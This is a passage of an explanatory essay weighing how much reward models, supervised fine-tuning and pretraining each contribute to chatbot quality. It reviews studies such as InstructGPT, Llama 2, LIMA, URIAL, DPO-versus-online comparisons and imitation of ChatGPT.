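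For Llama 2, Meta set the KL penalty's β to 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and rescaled the rewards to a standard spread. In the reweighting formula, a one-point lead in reward at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by e¹⁰⁰. A penalty that weak puts practically no limit on where the policy could end up. The limits came instead from the length of training, 200 to 400 updates in the PPO stage, and from the answers the policy happened to write.

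The second of these limits mattered most in the earlier rounds, which did not use PPO. In those rounds the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. The reward model could choose only among answers that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written. The smaller chatbots also learned from the selected answers, so some of their improvement came from a stronger starting model than their own. Despite this selection, the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, and the researchers fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier versions.

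### InstructGPT and its supervised twin

The most famous evidence for this view is that labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On its own, this result doesn't show what the reward model contributed, because the small model was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 with neither.

A better comparison holds the base model fixed. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 further in four ways and measured how often labellers preferred each resulting model's outputs to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions.

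| Later training given to GPT-3 175B | Preferred to the SFT model |
|---|---|
| About a million examples from T0 | 26.8% |
| About a million examples from FLAN | 29.8% |
| SFT on labellers' demonstrations | 50% (the model itself) |
| SFT, then PPO against the reward model | 73.4% |

All four models had the same pretraining, but labellers found them very different to use. This counts against any claim that the base model determines how good a chatbot will be. However, the differences among the first three rows came from the choice of examples. Only the increase from 50% to 73.4% came from training against the reward model.

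The Bradley-Terry model converts preference rates like these into score differences, which, unlike the percentages, should add up across comparisons. InstructGPT was preferred to the GPT-3 base model 85% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and to the SFT model 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to 1.0. By this estimate, the reinforcement learning stage supplied somewhat more than half of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, and SFT supplied the rest. The estimate is rough. InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, a smaller lead than it had over the SFT model, even though Ouyang and colleagues ranked the SFT model above the prompted GPT-3. The margins of error, two to four percentage points, are wide enough to explain the discrepancy.

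The SFT model in the table also differs slightly from the policy that entered reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but trained the starting policy for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The comparison therefore closely approximates the gain from the reward model.

The policy may have learned only the tastes of the people who trained the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had produced it.

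### Why judging can be easier than writing

In most published comparisons, training a policy against a separate reward model beats DPO on a fixed dataset. This is surprising at first, because the reward model learns what people prefer from a set of preference comparisons, and DPO can train the policy on those directly. Passing the data through another model can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any. Sampling new answers doesn't add human judgements either, since the reward model scores them.

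In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why the two routes give different results in practice. They first proved that both lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The main conditions are that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. Real training must therefore fail to meet at least one of the proof's conditions.

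Their explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. They illustrate this with a maze. A judge only needs to learn that reaching the exit without going through a wall is better than anything else, which a few examples can teach. Walking the maze requires knowing the best direction at every point, which takes far more examples to learn.

Preference data cover only a tiny part of the situations in which a chatbot will have to choose a next token. Many policies fit the data about equally well, and most of them would write poor answers to new prompts. If a simple rule separates good answers from bad ones, a reward model can learn it from the same data, because neural networks tend to find simple rules when they fit. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under this rule. This search is easier than DPO's because it covers only the policies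 that are best under some simple rule, while DPO has to search the much larger set of all policies the network could represent.

The difference also shows in the mathematics. Take the simplest version of the problem, with β equal to 1 and no starting policy to stay close to. Suppose the policy has written the partial answer s and is considering the token a. The value of that token depends on the rewards of all the complete answers y that could follow:

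$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ s,a} e^{\,r(y)}$$

The best policy chooses each token with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q takes every possible continuation into account. DPO trains a policy directly, so it has to learn Q, while a reward model has to learn only r, the quality of a finished answer. Reinforcement learning then does the hard part, getting from r to Q, with computation instead of additional human data.

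This is a specific way a reward model could teach a policy something that direct training on the same data would not. The reward model only needs to have learned its own, easier task better than the policy has learned its task; it doesn't need to contain more knowledge than the policy.

### When the advantage disappears

Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small open models. To make the comparison fair, they used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. In the offline version, they trained the policy on the original human preference pairs. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and they trained the policy on the best and worst. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same human preference pairs.

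The online version clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher when the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the round used no new human judgements.

There was also evidence against several other explanations for the online policy's advantage. Both policies trained for the same number of steps, so longer training does not explain it. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples merely made the optimisation easier. Online training also improved on the offline policy when the dataset was narrow, containing only summaries from the SFT model, which counts against the idea that the advantage comes from reward models making better use of varied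 data.

They also found that a standard reward model was more accurate at predicting held-out preferences, and better at selecting summaries in best-of-n, than the scores implied by a DPO policy. One would expect this if judging whole answers is easier to learn than choosing tokens.

If this explanation is right, online training's advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two cases. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, so choosing a whole answer differed little from choosing a next token. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, they replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. Predicting that score would require the reference summary for each post, and a model that could produce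 the reference summary could give it as its answer. Online training gave no improvement here, but another round of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its ceiling.

The theory also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited preference data, because the data would determine the right token in every situation. The researchers saw no sign of this with the data they had.

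These experiments are careful, but they cover one task and fairly small models. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their baseline was DPO, which already learns from preferences, so the experiments show the value of a separate reward model over direct training on comparisons. They do not measure its value over imitating good answers, the comparison that Meta's researchers had in mind.

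### The judge is a language model too

The main objection to crediting the reward model is that it is itself a fine-tuned language model. If it can tell a correct explanation of photosynthesis from a wrong one, it probably learned the difference in pretraining, not from preference labels.

The labels hold too little information to supply that kind of knowledge. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Even allowing for ties, a ranking of nine answers holds less than 23 bits of information, so all the rankings would fit into 100 kilobytes. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, each with four degrees of preference, would fit into about half a megabyte. That is enough to teach a model which qualities people care about, if it can already recognise those qualities, but far too little to teach it chemistry, French and contract law.

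Meta deliberately relied on this inherited knowledge by starting its reward models from versions of the chatbot, so that both would have the same knowledge. Its researchers worried that a mismatch might lead the reward model to favour invented facts.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, measured how much the choice of underlying model matters. They turned 40 chat models, with 0.5 billion to 10 billion parameters, into reward models. They trained the standard Bradley-Terry version of each with one pass through the same preference pairs, from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). They then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better answer higher.

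At the time, more than half of the top 30 entries in RewardBench's public ranking used Meta's Llama 3 models. Replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%, depending on size and training method. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did especially well. Since the preference data were the same, the improvement came from what the models had learned before they were trained on it.

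Ordinary benchmark results also predicted which models would make good judges. Several benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score. The highest was for ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. These benchmarks were less useful for identifying the very best judges. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better. Good judges thus tend to be models that are already good at what they have to judge.

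But only part of this inherited strength comes from pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues also built reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe.

| Model used to build the reward model | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| After SFT | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
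| After SFT and DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| After SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

SFT raised the overall score by 11 points. Most of the gain came in safety and difficult conversations, where the base model had done poorly, but reasoning also rose by almost seven points. The later stages then lowered it by four. A developer who builds a reward model from the best finished chatbot available may therefore get a worse reward model than one who starts from an earlier version. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences slightly degrades other abilities, though they had few models to test this on.

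This study measured only how well reward models rank answers. The researchers trained no chatbots, so the study doesn't show how much of the 14% would carry over to a chatbot trained with these reward models. They also used a small preference dataset, and the underlying model might matter less with a larger one.

### Love, freedom and the amount of preference data

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much preference data it would take to override the values a reward model inherits. They asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each one gave to every token in its vocabulary. In earlier work, a reward model based on Google's Gemma had scored variations of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama had scored "Freedom" highest, though the same developer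 had trained both on the same preference data.

The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. It used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency (individual achievement) and communion (relationships with others). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying chat models gave to these words, and in the probabilities from the versions that had only been pretrained.

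They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted, even after 77,000 preference pairs. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. Even then, reward models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones. Another team's reward models kept a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original network.

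These results concern values expressed in one-word answers, so they provide little direct evidence about capability. But they do show that a reward model begins with its base model's leanings and that preference data gradually change them. If the same pattern holds for capability, reward models trained on small datasets owe more to their base models than those trained on very large ones. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, though each yielded several comparisons.

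### Learning to judge from web text

If reward models owe so much to pretraining, it might be possible to train one without asking people for preferences. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, using 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages. They cut the text into pieces and split each piece into a beginning and a continuation. They then trained the reward model, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, to score the true continuation of each beginning above the continuations of other pieces. In a batch of 32 pieces, each beginning has one right continuation and 31 wrong ones, which makes 992 comparisons per batch.

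This raised the average score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points. Mathematics scores rose by up to 16.1 points, and safety scores rose too, although the training text had nothing to do with safety. The method worked well only when the wrong continuations were plausible. When the researchers split the text only between sentences, which left less closely related passages in each batch, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8.

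Fan and colleagues also trained policies against one of these reward models, built on Qwen2.5 7B. As a control, they used the same Qwen model with a newly added scoring layer and no reward training. For comparison, they used two Skywork reward models, whose developers had trained them on 26 million curated preference pairs. The table gives the share of MATH problems that each policy solved.

| Reward model used | Llama 3.2 3B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy |
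|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 7B, untrained as a judge | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on web text | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9% | 46.5% |

The untrained reward model raised the smaller policy's score by 13.1 points, and training the reward model on web text added only 2.1 more. Perhaps the new scoring layer happened to pick up features of good solutions that Qwen already represented. Or perhaps the policy could already solve many more problems than its first score suggested, and almost any reinforcement learning would have brought out that ability. Either way, most of the gain came from what one of the two models had learned before the reward model was trained to judge solutions.

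The untrained judge improved the larger policy by only half a point, while the best Skywork model improved it by 4.2. What the reward model had learned about judging therefore mattered more for this policy, which had less to gain from reinforcement learning itself. Skywork and Qwen differ in more than their preference data, so the experiment does not measure exactly how much the labels contributed. But it does show that the improvement from training against a reward model cannot all be attributed to what that model learned from people.

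### A small judge for a large policy

Defenders of the reward model can answer the objection that its strength is just pretraining by pointing to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for every policy they trained, including the one with 175 billion, and labellers still strongly preferred the result to the SFT model. This suggests that a reward model doesn't work by passing its own knowledge on to the policy, because it would then need at least as much knowledge as a policy 29 times its size.

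The choice was partly practical. Reward models with 175 billion parameters might predict preferences better, but their training was unstable and using them took a lot of compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that a much smaller reward model could select summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy. In Fan and colleagues' table, the best results came from the smallest judge.

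All this fits the idea that judging is easier than writing, but it does not show that a reward model can do without pretraining. OpenAI's reward model was itself a GPT-3 model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language tasks before training it on preference data. The researchers got similar results when they started from a plain GPT-3 or from an SFT model, but they did not try a network with no pretraining.

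A small reward model may also lack information that a large policy has. It can probably assess whether an answer is clear, polite and relevant to the question. It is less reliable at assessing whether an obscure claim is true, and a policy trained to raise its score may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Meta's researchers worried about this mismatch. It could help explain why reinforcement learning made InstructGPT invent facts more often than it had after SFT, although Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

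### What the judge's origins do to the question of credit

The objection and the reply are partly about different questions. The first is what the reward model contributes as a component of training. InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model depended on having a reward model, wherever the reward model got its ability. The second is what human feedback contributes as a source of information. To answer that, we have to exclude the knowledge the reward model inherited and count only the effect of the preference labels.

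No study described here completely separates the effect of the judge's base model from that of its preference data. Ahrabian and colleagues changed the base model while holding the preference data fixed, but trained no policies. Fan and colleagues trained policies against a judge before and after it had learned to judge, but that judge learned from web text. A full test would train the same policy against several judges, varying their base model and preference data one at a time.

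A reward model can also owe its ability to pretraining, so credit given to pretraining does not necessarily belong to the chatbot's own starting model. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, while its reward model had 6 billion. Some of what made its answers good may have come from the pretraining of that larger network. Pretraining could therefore deserve most of the credit for that chatbot even if its own starting model did not.

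## What supervised fine-tuning achieves without a reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward model, so if chatbots trained with SFT alone are as good as those made with RLHF, the reward model cannot be the main source of a chatbot's ability. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version 73% of the time, which seems to be strong evidence for the reward model's importance. But that SFT version learned from contractors' answers to only about 13,000 prompts, and better examples might have closed the gap.

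### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a group led from Meta, tried to find out how few examples a chatbot needs if the examples are good. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 400 of these from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote 200 answers themselves and adapted the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

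The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training only teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with a user. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good chatbot.

Zhou and colleagues gave 300 test prompts to LIMA and five other models. Crowd workers compared two answers at a time and either picked the better one or said that neither was significantly better. Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. DaVinci003 was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and Bard and Claude were Google's and Anthropic's chatbots as of April 2023. The last column is an estimate from *MetaAI*, a forum post criticising the study.

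| Rival | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Rival better | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The study's abstract reports a result of 43% against GPT-4, which counts ties as well as LIMA's wins. The critic objected that this makes LIMA look much closer to GPT-4 than it was. To remove the ties, the critic assumed that the difference in quality follows a normal distribution and that people call a tie when the difference is small. Under these assumptions, LIMA would win 29% of forced choices against GPT-4. Discarding the ties instead gives 24%.

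LIMA still did slightly better than DaVinci003, which had been through RLHF. But the two chatbots also had different base models, so LIMA may have won because LLaMA was the better base. Alpaca was the only rival with LIMA's base model, and it had no RLHF either. LIMA's win over Alpaca shows that a thousand good examples can beat 52,000 weaker ones. Zhou and colleagues did not train LLaMA 65B against a reward model, so their results don't show what one would have added.

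The critic also complained that LIMA had not been tested on standard benchmarks, so nobody could compare its knowledge, reasoning or coding with its rivals'. One commenter replied that human judgement is usually the better test, because benchmark questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. That is a fair defence of LIMA as a pleasant chatbot, but the hypothesis is about knowledge and abilities, which crowd workers may not check when they compare two answers.

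Reliability was another weak point. LIMA's training set included 13 prompts that called for a full or partial refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test on the rival models. They acknowledged that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. The critic argued that RLHF is meant to prevent such failures, and that a comparison using one answer per prompt hardly measures whether it does. In its account of Llama 2, Meta likewise credited the reward model with removing the worst answers.

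The study's best evidence for the hypothesis concerns conversation. All 1,000 training examples had a single question and answer, yet LIMA could hold a conversation. In six of ten test conversations, however, it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 sample dialogues and trained it again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a network how conversation works, so LIMA must have learned most of that in pretraining.

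### Prompting without any training

If the base model already has these abilities, a prompt might bring them out without further training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much later training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most probable token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked where the chat model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

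The chatbot's token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The rest were mostly tokens that conveyed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", or that began a list. Words that stated facts were mostly the base model's most likely token. The differences shrank as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues found much the same pattern in two chatbots trained with supervised fine-tuning alone.

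These figures make the base model look more capable than it would be by itself, because at every position it was continuing text that the chatbot had written. It would have preferred a different token about once every four or five tokens, and each different choice could have changed the rest of the answer. A few tokens can change nearly everything that follows, as when an answer to a dangerous request starts with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". So the count shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would have started one.

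Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, to supply the missing start. It puts general instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to another 200. With a plain template, the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 3.33. With URIAL it averaged 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's RLHF version, and its safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.96. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, URIAL scored 4.33, below the RLHF version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL for every task, because coding and mathematics might still need training.

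The near-tie did not recur on other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which a chatbot answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten.

| Base model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
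| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on first questions, a point below the finished GPT-4, but 5.04 on follow-ups, four points below. URIAL's examples contained no follow-ups, which explains some of this. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples for Llama 3.1 8B, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 scored by Meta's chatbot. Adding more single-exchange examples stopped helping at about 10 to 30 examples.

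The prompted GPT-4 base model scored below the prompted Llama 2 70B, even though the finished GPT-4 was far ahead of the finished Llama 2. A better base model does not always make a better assistant when it gets only a short prompt. But the developers' chatbots had been through SFT and usually preference training too, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining gap a reward model closed.

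Another of Zhao and colleagues' findings supports the starting-model view. With the settings Lin and colleagues had used, which always take the most probable token and penalise repetition, Mistral's base model scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples in its prompt, against 7.00 with URIAL. So part of what looks like an inability to follow instructions comes from sampling unlikely tokens, and fine-tuning makes a model much less sensitive to how its tokens are sampled.

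### Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers

A better test of SFT would compare it with preference training using the same base model, prompts and source of help. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, with strong chatbots in place of human labellers. They asked whether a chatbot such as GPT-4 is more useful for training another model as a "teacher", writing answers for it to imitate, or as a "critic", judging which of two answers is better.

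Sharma and colleagues reproduced the usual recipe for open chatbots. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had written the answers in these conversations, and the recipe combined them with GPT-4's judgements.

1. They fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. More SFT data of this kind added little.
2. For each of the other prompts, they paired an answer from the fine-tuned model with GPT-3.5's answer and asked GPT-4 which was better.
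3. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model only on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The final test was AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to DaVinci003's on 805 instructions. GPT-4 was again the judge, which should have favoured the model trained on its preferences.

Training on GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers improved on that SFT alone by more than ten percentage points for most base models. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-stage training for every base model tested. The result was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the judgements, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of preference training therefore came from bringing in GPT-4 after a weaker teacher.

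Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only if the base model is strong enough and the critic is more capable than the teacher. They based the first condition on Llama 7B, which feedback barely improved. To test whether Llama 7B's own answers were too poor to learn from, they swapped its preference pairs with those of Mistral 7B.

| Model trained | On pairs with Llama 7B's answers | On pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
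|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the base model raised the win rate by 23.5 points with either set of pairs, while changing the pairs raised it by only 2.6 points with either model. This is strong evidence that the base model limits what preference training can achieve. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the judgements, because GPT-4 judged both sets.

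To explain why imitation could outperform feedback, they simulated a problem with 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback on the student's own answers improved them, but the student almost never produced a top answer for the reward to reinforce, which is the same limit as in the reweighting formula. Imitating the teacher moved the student straight to the 80th percentile. Feedback could still do something imitation could not if the student already wrote some answers better than the teacher's, because it could make those answers common.

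Sharma and colleagues warned against extending their result to human feedback. GPT-4 writes an answer about as easily as it compares two, and writing may even cost less, since a comparison requires reading both answers. People find judging easier than writing, as Meta's researchers also argued for Llama 2. Someone who writes weak demonstrations can therefore still judge answers well, and in that case feedback ought to help. So Sharma and colleagues' result is compatible with InstructGPT's large gain over SFT on human demonstrations.

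### When the examples are weaker than the model

SFT depends on having examples better than what the model already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens without them. The researchers took a standard preference dataset and removed every answer from models roughly as good as, or better than, the ones they planned to train. This left pairs of a weak answer and a weaker one. They then trained two of Meta's finished chatbots, either by SFT on the better answer in each pair or by DPO on both answers. They scored each resulting model by its average over eight benchmarks.

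| Model | Before | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT pulled the models down towards the weak answers, while DPO improved them slightly with the same data. A simpler experiment shows why. The 3-billion-parameter model put an average of 5.9 bold headings in its answers. SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81, with almost every word a heading. SFT trains the model to imitate the answers it is given, while DPO trains it to favor what distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, in this case more headings, so it can end up using far more than either answer did.

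This also worked at a useful scale when Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched the finished Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although the finished model had learned from much larger models' answers that GPT-4o had rated. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between SFT and preference training for Qwen3 8B, a newer model. The developers of Olmo 3 built their preference pairs in a similar way.

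SFT alone therefore does not always suffice, and comparisons can teach a model something that imitation does not. But this is only indirect evidence that the reward model matters. DPO does not use one, and Geng and colleagues did not need a judge for their Tülu experiment because they assumed that the larger model's answer was better. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that developers who can train a reliable reward model commonly do SFT first and then reinforcement learning, and that this typically gives the best reported results.

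### Rewards that arrive second-hand

Even if SFT alone produces an excellent chatbot, its ability does not necessarily come from the base model, because the example answers may come from a chatbot trained on human preferences, as many of Tülu 3's did. In the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, they came from GPT-4. A model trained to imitate GPT-4's answers learns indirectly from OpenAI's reward model, which helped shape them.

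Prompting has the same problem. Lin and colleagues modelled URIAL's sample answers on those of ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The samples copy those chatbots' habit of answering in lists, which the researchers thought probably came from human feedback. When a base model imitates these samples and GPT-4 rates the result highly, the rating may be partly due to OpenAI's preference data.

LIMA is a cleaner case because people wrote its examples, but other people's preferences helped to select them. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and used the top answer only if readers had given it a score of at least ten. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the filters for quality and style lowered its score by half a point on a six-point scale. No reward model learned from the readers' votes, but those votes were human preferences and affected what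 LIMA learned.

The clearest example comes from R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME mathematics problems on a single try, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chatbot with the same base model, solved 39.2%. A version trained by reinforcement learning without SFT solved 77.9%. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, using about 800,000 examples for the Qwen models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that these fine-tuned models did better than the small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

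The students' teacher had become good at these problems through reinforcement learning, so their success shows that SFT can transfer the results of one model's reward training to another model. It doesn't establish that SFT is better than reinforcement learning or that the small base models had the ability all along. Nor is it evidence for learned reward models in particular, because the teacher's rewards came mostly from automatic checks.

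However, a better teacher does not guarantee a better student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on the same questions, each with answers from a different teacher, and tested how well they learned from material in their prompts. The strongest teacher scored 27.0 and produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7, while a teacher that scored 23.9 produced the best student, which scored 22.8. The source of the answers therefore affects the result even when the base model and the questions stay the same.

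Comparing a reward model with SFT avoids the second-hand problem only if people wrote the SFT answers. InstructGPT's SFT model was trained on answers written by people, and further training with a reward model greatly increased how often people preferred its output.

### Style without ability

What a model learns from another model's answers also depends on what one measures. In early 2023 many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that they had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations.

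Crowd workers compared the best imitator with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
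|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The imitators sounded as confident as ChatGPT, and crowd workers without special knowledge often missed the imitators' errors. The imitators also became less toxic because they had copied ChatGPT's way of declining some requests.

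Fine-tuning on more conversations barely raised the benchmark scores, but using a larger base model raised them steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use knowledge it already has. Their results support this well for factual knowledge. They also show that a new base model easily acquires the manner and caution that OpenAI deliberately trained into ChatGPT. A high preference score for an imitator is therefore poor evidence of what its base model contributed.

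The last row of the table shows that about 6,000 targeted examples brought the imitators much closer to ChatGPT on that one task, which limits the conclusion. DeepSeek's student models also learned more than style, perhaps because they started from stronger base models and R1's answers included the full reasoning.

### Skills that keep improving

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a small number of examples will bring out nearly everything a model can do. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks that mostly have checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with up to about 10,000 examples. Performance, P, rose with the number of examples, D, roughly as a power law:

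$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

They fitted b separately for each model and task. If b were 10, ten times as many examples would raise the score by about 26%. Growth like this has to stop before accuracy reaches 100%, but they did not see the early plateau that the hypothesis predicts.

They then had GPT-4o sort the errors that Llama 3 8B made on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Most of the improvement in formatting came within the first 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. The hypothesis was therefore right about format, but performance on the task itself needed much more training.

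Another of their experiments casts doubt on the way LIMA was judged. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time and the other model's less than 1%. It favored the chatty style and overlooked the wrong answers. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model, so a judge's preference is not always this misleading.

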